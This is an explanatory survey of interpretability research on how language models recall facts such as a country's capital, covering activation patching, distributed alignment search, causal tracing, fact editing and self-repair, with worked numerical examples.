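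For example, suppose each state has only two numbers and we patch along a single direction, (0.6, 0.8). If *h_o* = (2, 1), its coordinate along that direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If *h_c* = (1, 8), its coordinate is 7. The patch adds the difference, 5, along that direction, giving (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). The new state's coordinate is 7, as in the counterfactual run, and its coordinate in the perpendicular direction is unchanged.

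The direction can come from a linear probe, as in one of Wong and colleagues' experiments. But such a direction may have little effect on the answer, so researchers often search for directions that do affect it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

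They use an example network to explain why single neurons may be the wrong place to look. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. It first rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two neurons holds a mixture of both. It then adds the neurons' values, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive. The neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 for inputs (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1).

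Suppose we try to change the first input from 0 to 1 by copying the first neuron's value from the second run into the first run. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still answers "false". If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, we get exactly the state for (1, 1) and the answer becomes "true". The network represents the two inputs separately, along directions that don't match its neurons.

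In a language model, nobody knows the rotation *R* in advance, so the search has to learn it. The researcher states a hypothesis about the calculation, works out which answer each patch should produce, and adjusts *R* by gradient descent to make the patched model give those answers as often as possible. The model's weights stay fixed.

Feucht and colleagues patched activations in Llama 3.1 8B as it answered questions about months. If a patch copies only the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer "December", two months after October. They drew 4,096 pairs from prompts the model answered correctly, using 3,584 for training and 512 for testing.

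The score for such a search is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer. For the starting month, Feucht and colleagues reached 93.4% with eight directions at layer 18. For the first number in prompts of the form "a+b=", their best result at the same point was 61.7%, with 16 directions. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried several numbers of directions and kept the one with the best test score. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of the method that also learns the number of directions.

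### Noise, replacement and the choice of metric

Early work on factual recall often used no counterfactual prompt. In 2022, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject's embeddings, then restored states one group at a time. The largest effects came from MLPs in the early-middle layers at the subject's last token. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested how much this result depended on the noise.

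In one study, researchers built 145 pairs of factual prompts with matching lengths, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and ran them on GPT-2 XL. They corrupted each prompt's subject, either by adding noise or by replacing it with the other subject in the pair, and then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with replacement. Across different group sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with replacement.

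Restoring layers in groups also sharpened the peak. In the noise experiments, the peak effect of restoring five layers together was 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. A large effect from restoring a group therefore doesn't show that any single layer in it has a large effect.

Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peaks. When Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers produced peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. The two methods gave nearly the same results for multiplication.

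They attribute this to noise pushing the model into states it does not normally reach, and they found some evidence for this in a task about names. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". On intact prompts, the heads that copy the answer to the last position gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and these heads switched to "John". Adding noise to the second "John" instead split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring an earlier set of heads recovered the full logit difference when the name had been replaced, but only about half of it when noise had been added.

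The choice of metric also affected the results. In the factual prompts with replaced subjects, Zhang and Nanda compared the effects of restoring MLPs at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. The last token's total effect was 4.33 times as large when measured by the probability of the right answer, but 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference.

How much a probability changes depends heavily on where it starts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the names task, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03 after replacement, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda found one such attention head using logit difference after missing it with probability.

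Dividing by a small probability causes the opposite problem. Zhang and Nanda traced a very sharp peak in arithmetic results to a metric that did this. With such a metric, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is a ninefold gain, even though the model would still almost never give the answer.

These experiments used models that are now old, but later advice largely agrees with them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend counterfactual prompts over noise and over zero or mean ablation. They suggest computing several metrics and trusting logit difference most when the metrics disagree, and they consider accuracy better for checking a finished circuit than for finding one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds tests on new families of prompts and control patches that copy unrelated states. A good control has to be able to fail for reasons other than a mistake in the code. Patching the state at "The" would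 not meet this standard, because no country has appeared yet and the state is therefore identical in the France and Italy runs.

### States the model never normally reaches

Matched prompts reduce the problem with noise because every copied state comes from a run on a real prompt. But the patched run still combines states from two prompts. If a researcher copies the state at "France" into the Italy run at layer 20, the position of "is" may already have received information about Italy. In that case, the run contains information about both countries, which neither prompt would produce by itself.

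Combining parts of different states can also produce a state outside the model's natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

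Changing a model's activations can create a state the model doesn't produce naturally. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also produce the predicted answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units that sorts states into classes A and B. Natural A states activate the first or second unit, and no natural state activates the third. When they added the average difference between the classes to a B state, the network switched to A as predicted, but only because the third unit became active, so a researcher who looked only at the output would have counted this as a success.

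Learned subspaces are especially prone to this problem, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an interpretability illusion. Suppose the first coordinate of a state is −1 for Italy and +1 for France, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is always 0, but raising it to 1 would make the model answer "Paris". The model uses neither coordinate to tell the countries apart. Yet patching from the France state (1, 0) into the Italy state (−1, 0) along the diagonal between the two axes gives (0, 1), which changes the answer to "Paris". A search that rewards correct answers could easily settle on this diagonal.

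To measure the risk, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models' answers did not change. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", distributed alignment search found the pathways when they used neurons outside their normal range, and between 81% and 100% of its successful patches got most of their effect from the planted pathways.

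The problem was rarer in the same models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful patches of the usual kinds depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range, and none of the patches that copied a whole state did. However, the check caught at most 2.6% of wrong-route successes when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, compared with 80% to 94% when planted pathways pushed neurons out of range. Liu and Chen tested verb agreement and pronouns, so the rates may differ for facts and sums.

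As safeguards, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states lie from natural ones and repeating each patch in different contexts, since a patch that seems harmless in one context can change the answer in another. In their search on GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalized patches that made later layers behave unusually. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the patches still succeeded 87% to 89% of the time.

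## How a model gets from a country to its capital

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model could retrieve "Paris" at the position of "France", or only after information about the country has moved to the position of "is". Researchers published evidence for both between 2022 and 2024, mostly from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, which are now old. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have repeated parts of this work on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

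### Two places where a clean state restores the answer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the noise version of the three-run procedure, which they call causal tracing. Across 1,000 factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring a single state helped most in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the model's answer is computed from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. The last token of "The Space Needle" is the first position where the model can use the whole name. "France" is usually a single token, so that token is also the last.

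Meng and colleagues recovered up to 6.6 points by restoring only the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When they restored early states at that position but held its MLPs at their noisy values, the states in the lowest layers lost their effect. Holding attention at its noisy values made no similar difference, so the early states seem to affect the answer through the MLPs above them.

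They proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a state that identifies the subject and add memorised properties of the subject, which attention in higher layers then copies to the last position. The tracing results support only part of this proposal. They show that the state at the subject matters and that MLPs there help build it, but that state might hold only a clear representation of "France", and the model might retrieve "Paris" later. Zhang and Nanda later found that the noise may also have exaggerated how sharply the effect peaks.

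### Enrichment, relation, extraction

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied when information reaches the last position in the prompt. They took CounterFact prompts that each model answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, and blocked the last position from attending to certain words at certain layers (attention knockout). Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the request therefore reached the last position before information about the subject, whichever came first in the prompt.

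They describe recall as three steps:

1. Early MLPs enrich the state at the subject's last token with many of its attributes.
2. Attention moves information about the relation to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use that information to extract the requested attribute from the subject's state.

One test for enrichment applies the logit lens to the subject's last token and counts how many of the top 50 words also appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to almost 50% in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok", so the list mixes true attributes with loosely related words. Setting the MLP outputs to zero over ten early layers cut the share by about 88%, while setting the attention outputs to zero cut it by less than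 30%.

For the third step, Geva and colleagues examined what each attention layer adds to the last position. They counted an extraction whenever the top word in that addition matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer performed an extraction for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the rate for attention layers to 30.2%. When extraction happened, the right word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so the heads were not simply copying a finished answer.

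They also tested whether extraction depends on the enriched state by giving later attention layers the subject's state from a much earlier layer. A head in layer 30, for example, would read "France" as it stood at layer 1. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Using early states for the other words lowered it less, which suggests that those words need little processing before the heads can use them.

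This is good evidence that the subject's state gains something useful as it passes through the early layers. The evidence that every recalled fact follows the three steps is weaker, since almost a third of the prompts had no extraction in any attention layer. Saynova and colleagues appear to have later checked the same GPT-2 XL sample for guesses, so the averages may mix recall with guessing.

### "Poland" first, then "Warsaw"

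In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) applied the logit lens to the last position of prompts that gave one solved example, about France, and then asked for the capital of Poland. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, "Poland" was the top word at layer 18, and the MLP in layer 19 replaced it with "Warsaw".

They call the stage in which the country appears "argument formation" and the switch to the capital "function application", by analogy with a program that prepares an input and then runs get_capital on it. They saw the same switch in models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.

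To test whether the MLP switches the prediction from a country to its capital, Merullo and colleagues saved its output from the Poland prompt and used it to replace the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 on a prompt that had nothing to do with capitals. That prompt repeated three random words and a country, as in "table mug free China", so the model would normally predict "China". After the replacement, "Beijing" became the model's top prediction.

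Across all countries tested, the transplant moved the right capital from about rank 10 to about rank 3 and made it the top word in 21.3% of cases. It had no real effect in about 37% of cases, where the country's name usually stayed on top. In some other failures, the model gave the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

The average ranks make the transplant look more reliable than it was, because they come from averaging reciprocals (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on), which gives first places heavy weight. With an average reciprocal of 1/3 and 21.3% of cases in first place, the other cases average (0.333 − 0.213) / 0.787, or about 0.15, which corresponds to sixth or seventh place.

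It may seem odd that a vector saved from a prompt about Poland can produce "Beijing". Let *x* be the state before the update, *o* the transplanted vector, and *w* the output vector for each city. Leaving aside normalisation and any later processing,

$$\text{logit}(\text{Beijing}) - \text{logit}(\text{Warsaw}) = (w_B - w_W)\cdot x + (w_B - w_W)\cdot o$$

The last term is the same for every country. So if the model answers "Beijing" for China and "Warsaw" for Poland, the difference must come from *x*. Suppose the state for China gives "China" a logit of 10, "Beijing" 7 and "Warsaw" 3, and the vector lowers the logits of country names by 4 and raises those of capitals by 2. "Beijing" then wins with 9, against 6 for "China" and 5 for "Warsaw". The transplanted vector can make the model answer with a capital, but the state must already give the right capital a higher logit than the other capitals.

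The MLP update therefore supplies only part of the link between China and Beijing. The rest must be present before the update, perhaps because the two words have similar vectors or because earlier layers added it. Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as country and capital, and the transplant worked less well for capitals in GPT-J.

### The heads that carry the country in GPT-2 small

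Lv and colleagues asked how the country reaches the last position in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Using path patching, they found that head 8 in layer 9 (L9H8) and head 0 in layer 10 (L10H0) had the largest direct effect on the right answer. Both attend mainly to the country. The more they attend to it, the more strongly their output points towards the country's name, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90.

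L9H8 also does some of the conversion. When Lv and colleagues decoded what it takes from the country's position, they found correct capitals among the top five words. Its weights could even map some countries' raw embeddings to their capitals. After layer 9, the country's name still had a higher probability than the capital, but the MLP in layer 10 reversed the order.

The logit lens did not show this step. Decoding the layer 10 MLP's output alone gave neither the country nor the capital, because the output is almost perpendicular to the vectors for both words. Lv and colleagues used a regression to split MLP outputs into rescaled copies of the attention heads' outputs and a term that is the same for every prompt. Based on the regression, the layer 9 MLP appears to slightly strengthen L9H8's output and weaken that of most other heads.

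In layer 10, the constant is the main contributor to the step from country to capital. When projected onto the plane containing the country's and capital's vectors, it pointed almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. For any one pair of words, a random direction in a plane comes that close about one time in ten, so the figure is less striking than it would be in the model's full 768 dimensions. GPT-2 large gave a similar result of 0.821. Like the transplanted vector, a constant cannot determine whether the answer is Paris or Warsaw, so the country-specific part must come from elsewhere, such as L9H8.

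The last layer then lowers the probability of the correct capital. Its heads mix in common words such as "and", and its MLP pushes the state towards an average word. When Lv and colleagues cancelled both effects in GPT-2 small, the probability of the capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. Merullo and colleagues had reported that the last layers did not change the answer, because the team tracked the answer's rank, which can stay at 1 while its probability falls.

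### Partial answers that add up

In *Summing Up The Facts* (2023), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda argue that no single component needs to determine the answer on its own. They studied the open model Pythia 2.8B on prompts such as "Fact: Germany has capital city". They measured each component's direct contribution to the logits of the right answer, other words connected with the country, and other capitals. They also split each head's contribution by the part of the prompt it came from.

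| Component | Main source | What it raises for Germany's capital |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "Germany" | Facts about Germany, which may include "Berlin" |
| Relation heads | "has capital city" | Many capitals, including "Berlin", "London" and "Rome" |
| Mixed heads | Both | "Berlin" from the country, and many capitals from the request |
| MLPs at the last position | The state there | Many capitals |

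Subject heads can raise the scores of words that are related to the subject but don't fit the prompt. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads have the opposite weakness and raise much the same list of capitals for every country. Adding their outputs can still produce the right answer when neither group singles it out. For Germany, if the subject heads add 3 to "Berlin", "Rhine" and "BMW", and the relation heads add 2 to "Berlin", "London" and "Rome", then "Berlin" gets 5 and nothing else gets more than 3.

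Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a model that checks whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 if the number is even, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, subtracts 1.5 and answers "true" if the result is positive. For 12 the total is 0.5, while for 8 and 9 it is −0.5. They suggest that combining several short calculations like these may be easier for a model than learning one long one.

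The additive account explains how relation heads can help produce the right capital even though they promote capitals in general, whatever the country. Patching between France and Italy cannot reveal components such as these heads.

The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. Chughtai and colleagues call an attention head a subject head if its contribution from the subject is more than ten times its contribution from the relation, but this ratio varies continuously across heads. They mainly measured direct contributions, so the relation may still affect a subject head by changing where it attends. Their preliminary results also suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

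### Inside the lookup: athletes and sports

In all these accounts, some part of the network links a subject to its attributes. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain that link neuron by neuron. They used athletes rather than countries because a country's name is often one token, whereas "Michael" and "Jordan" identify the basketball player only together.

In one study, researchers gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", each preceded by a solved example about golf. They kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name at its last token. MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a state from which a linear probe can read the sport, and later attention heads carry the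 sport to the end of the prompt. This broadly agrees with the three-step account.

The second part of the series, from Google DeepMind, tests how much of the model this task needs. One attention head, L16H20, does much of the extraction. The researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear readout built from that head's weights and the model's output weights, and accuracy was still 98%. They then removed the text before the name and replaced attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with averages. Accuracy was still 85% when they read the sport after layer 6, and up to 94% when they included more MLP layers. Random guessing among three sports would give about 33%.

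Explaining the MLPs themselves was much harder. Nanda and colleagues found evidence against their first hypothesis, that certain neurons respond to "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and supply every fact the model has stored about him in one step. If that were true, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. But when the researchers patched neurons one at a time, a neuron's effect on one fact correlated little with its effect on others. The MLP layers also depended on one another's outputs, which a single step would not require.

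The researchers next considered whether the first few MLPs give every name a distinctive code, regardless of whether the model knows the person, and later MLPs use that code to look up the sport. A pure code would carry no information about the sport, but probes predicted the sport with increasing accuracy throughout those early layers. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones as early as layers 1 and 2.

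Part of the idea may still be right. The state for "Michael Jordan" differs from a combination of the states for other Michaels and other Jordans. This could help the model avoid treating an unknown "Michael Duncan" as a basketball player just because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both are.

Nanda and colleagues suspect that there may be no simpler explanation. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport barely helps predict George Brett's, so the network has to store each pair separately, and storing them in an orderly way would have no advantage. The same is true of most capitals. The failure of their hypotheses doesn't prove that no simpler explanation exists, since a different hypothesis might succeed. Nanda later called the results "fairly negative". So for this task researchers can say which layers perform the lookup and what they produce, but not how individual neurons do it.

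### Whether the accounts conflict

The accounts differ most over what information moves from the "France" position to the "is" position. In the three-step account, attention extracts the capital from the "France" position, while Merullo and colleagues observed the country reaching the "is" position before the capital appeared there.

Differences between models cannot explain all of this, because both groups studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Word order does not resolve it either. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that earlier work showed extraction can also happen at the relation and at the end of the prompt when the relation follows the subject. But Merullo and colleagues and Lv and colleagues put "capital" before the country, which lets a model find the capital at the country's position, and they still saw the country's name appear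 at the end.

A better explanation is that the two groups measured different things. Geva and colleagues decoded what one attention layer adds, while Merullo and colleagues decoded the whole state after all the additions so far. An attention layer can add more of "Paris" than of any other word while "France" is still the top word decoded from the whole state. L9H8 shows that one head can supply both the country and part of the answer. The studies also used different prompts. Merullo and colleagues used one-to-one relations such as capitals, while Geva and colleagues used the broader CounterFact set.

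*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured the layers at which the relation and the country take effect in four newer models. Agarwal copied the state at the last token from one prompt into another. If a state from a prompt about France's language makes the model answer "French" when asked for France's capital, the relation has taken effect. If a state from a prompt about Japan's capital makes it answer "Tokyo", the country has taken effect. The table gives the first layer at which each kind of transfer succeeded more than 40% of the time and did so again at the next layer tested. The country column averages over eight tasks, including plurals and past tenses.

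| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes effect | Country or other input takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The order stayed the same with a threshold of 50%, but the gaps shrank to between 4 and 10 layers. Agarwal also copied a state from a prompt about one country's language (such as Japan's) into a prompt about another country's capital (such as France's). At the best middle layer in each model, the answer was the second country's language ("French") in 79% to 86% of cases and the first country's ("Japanese") in at most 11%. So the middle-layer state carried the request for a language but not the country it came from.

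He also copied the state at the country's own token. This changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases in early layers, but in only 2% to 4% in late layers, after the model had moved the information to later tokens. These results support the order in the three-step account but don't show what information moves. In the earliest layers, copying the state at "Japan" is much like typing "Japan" into the prompt. At the last position, a state could produce "Tokyo" because it contains "Tokyo", or because it contains "Japan" and a request for a capital, which later layers combine.

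Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tried to separate these possibilities with questions about which continent a country is in. They compared Qwen2.5 3B's states at the end of questions about different countries and found two directions that distinguish Africa, Asia and Europe. They treated most of the remaining difference between two countries as information about which country the question names. Reversing this remainder in the middle of the network, where the continent information was still forming, changed both that information in later layers and the answer. This suggests that information about the country reaches the end of the question before the model has finished finding the answer, as Merullo and colleagues proposed.

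The evidence is not conclusive. Wei and colleagues found the continent directions from only six countries, so some continent information may remain in what they call the request. A related experiment with two countries in each question gave mixed results. In Gemma, the period when the request mattered partly overlapped with the period when the answer did, while in Llama they found no sustained period when the request mattered. In two-step questions about US cities, *MicroLens* (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B also brings the state's name to the last token before the name of the state's capital.

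### Recall in newer models

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) also found the two sites from causal tracing in every language model it tested, with early layers mattering at the subject and middle-to-late layers at the last token. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, both sites appeared when a picture replaced the subject's name. At the early site, however, both attention and MLPs mattered.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly answered prompts for each. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs at the subject's last token helped most. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention also had a large effect. The researchers conclude from this and a knockout experiment that these models store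 much of their factual knowledge in attention.

Another of Choe and colleagues' own tests suggests the opposite. When they restored a clean state in Qwen2.5 1.5B, holding the most influential attention layer at its noisy value removed only 8% of the benefit, while doing the same to the most influential MLP removed 84%. They argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer, so they relied on the knockout experiment, which set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero. In most Qwen models, the predictions contained far fewer words related to the subject when they removed early attention.

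The athlete study suggests another explanation. Early attention has to combine the parts of a name before any MLP can look it up, so removing it would prevent recall even if the MLPs held every fact. Results also varied within the Llama family, where Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the knockout test and Llama 3.1 8B depended on early MLPs. One DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. The knockout results are good evidence that early attention matters more in some models than in others, but weaker evidence that those models store facts there.

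Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found evidence of processing at both the subject and the last position in the same models. They used prompts about facts that change over time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The right answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

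In two prompts that differed only in the year, copying the state at the last token of the player's name from one prompt to the other made the model favour the correct club for the copied year more and the other year's club less. The average for the remaining clubs barely moved. A general "2010" signal estimated from other subjects produced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change was specific to the player. Since "played for" comes after the name, the state already favoured a particular club before the model processed the request. This supports the idea of an enriched subject. It also adds to the athlete study, in which the text before a name made little difference, perhaps because an athlete's sport seldom changes while his club often does.

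The last position also read the year directly, from the middle layers onwards, and MLPs in the upper layers turned it into a preference for the right club. Niwa and colleagues found that the two routes' contributions add together and that the models use both on most prompts. The balance between the routes depended on the relation, and the pattern was similar in all four models. The answer to a question about a capital rarely depends on the year, so these experiments don't show how much of the computation happens at "France" and how much at "is".

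## Whether one place in the network holds a fact

Meng and colleagues took their tracing results as evidence that a model stores facts such as France's capital in its middle-layer MLPs. This view is still common. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (November 2026), on correcting outdated facts, states as background that MLPs store facts, although Choe and colleagues had found a larger role for early attention in Qwen models. Where facts are stored matters in practice because anyone who wants to correct or delete one has to decide which weights to change.

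On this view, an MLP's second matrix, *W*, works like a lookup table. The state at "France" produces a vector *k*, the key, and multiplying it by *W* gives a value that later layers turn into "Paris". To make the model answer "Rome", a researcher finds a new value that leads to "Rome" and changes the matrix so that it returns this value for the same key. The smallest change that does so is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad (W+\Delta)\,k = v_{\text{new}}$$

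The result for another country's key changes only to the extent that the key overlaps with *k*. ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, uses a version of this formula that better protects other facts.

The formula works for any matrix and any nonzero key, even if the matrix had nothing to do with Paris before. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the matrix stored the old fact. Some researchers still draw that conclusion. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), for example, reports that Llama models store medical knowledge mainly in shallow layers, because edits to layers 4 to 8 worked best.

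### Four questions in one

"Where is the fact?" can mean at least four things:

| Question | What would answer it for France's capital |
|---|---|
| Which weights store it? | The weights that training changed to link France with Paris |
| Where can a researcher read it? | The layers and token positions where a lens or linear probe recovers "Paris" |
| Which components does the model need? | The components whose removal stops the model from answering "Paris" |
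| Where can a researcher edit it? | The weights that can be changed to make the model answer "Rome" |

Probing, removing and editing parts of the network can give different answers about where it holds a fact. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 adds "Paris" to the state at "France", and two attention heads in layer 20 can each carry it to "is". Layer 5 stores the fact, but a probe can read it at "France" in every layer from 5 onwards. Removing only one of the heads doesn't change the model's answer, because the other can still carry "Paris". A researcher could also make the model answer "Rome" by editing layer 10, which never stored the fact, to subtract "Paris" and add "Rome" whenever it receives the state for France.

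### Where edits work

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit. They took 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the right answer's probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. They then used ROME at the same layer to insert a false answer and measured how far the edit raised that answer's probability towards 100%.

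Layers with larger tracing effects were not reliably better places to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Tracing had little to predict in this first test, since average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing the right answer or strengthening it. Across these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more unexplained than in the first test, but tracing still accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what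 several other layers add. They also argue that tracing shows which states carry information about a fact, and that this is a different question from where best to intervene.

Their models had at most six billion parameters, but a later experiment on a different behaviour found a similar problem. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used linear probes to choose the 16 of Alpaca 7B's 1,024 attention heads that best separated truthful answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often did almost nothing. But when the researchers trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random heads often worked just as well, so the simple edit's success is weaker evidence that the chosen heads were special than it seems. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked as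 well as fine-tuning the whole model. Truthfulness is much broader than a single fact such as a country's capital, so single facts may behave differently.

To test methods for finding where a model stores a fact, researchers need a model in which they already know the location. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, made such models by further training two OLMo models on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried three existing methods for making a model forget some of these details, and a fourth that could change only the weights assigned to those details.

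For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method suppressed the answers almost as well as the restricted one, but the weights it changed were barely related to the weights that stored the addresses. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.515 for changing the right weights, compared with 0.915 for the restricted method. When Boglioni and colleagues trained the models on other people's details and then prompted them repeatedly, more of the "forgotten" addresses came back after the existing methods than after the restricted one. For phone numbers and driving licence numbers, the best existing method held up as well as the restricted one.

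So a researcher can change an answer without finding where the model stores it, but the change may be easier to undo. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) had similarly proposed editing the MLPs that look a fact up, because the model might still output a fact left in its states by another route. *LACUNA* doesn't show where ordinary models store facts, since its designers chose the weights at random.

### When other components compensate

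Removing a component should show whether the model needs it, but self-repair by other components often makes up part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit for "Paris". If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

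McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in factual recall. In a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output from other prompts. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

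Rushing and Nanda measured repair on ordinary text rather than factual prompts. The amount varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss caused by removing a head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from layer normalisation. Removing a head's output tends to make the final state vector shorter, and normalisation then scales up what remains, including other contributions to the right answer.

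Self-repair can hide a whole group of components. In the task about John and Mary, three attention heads in GPT-2 small do much of the copying of the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. A backup head can look irrelevant while the three main heads are present, so Gong and colleagues search for backups by measuring each head's effect both with the main heads present and with them removed.

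Most accounts describe backups as components that switch on after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing these neurons' signal, the researchers varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later component usually followed a straight line:

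$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

If *b* is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in a normal run, which counts against the verdict, and +1 when the signal is removed. It responds to its input by the same rule in both runs, even though the change looks like a rescue. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well, whereas a component that switched on at some threshold would have produced a bend.

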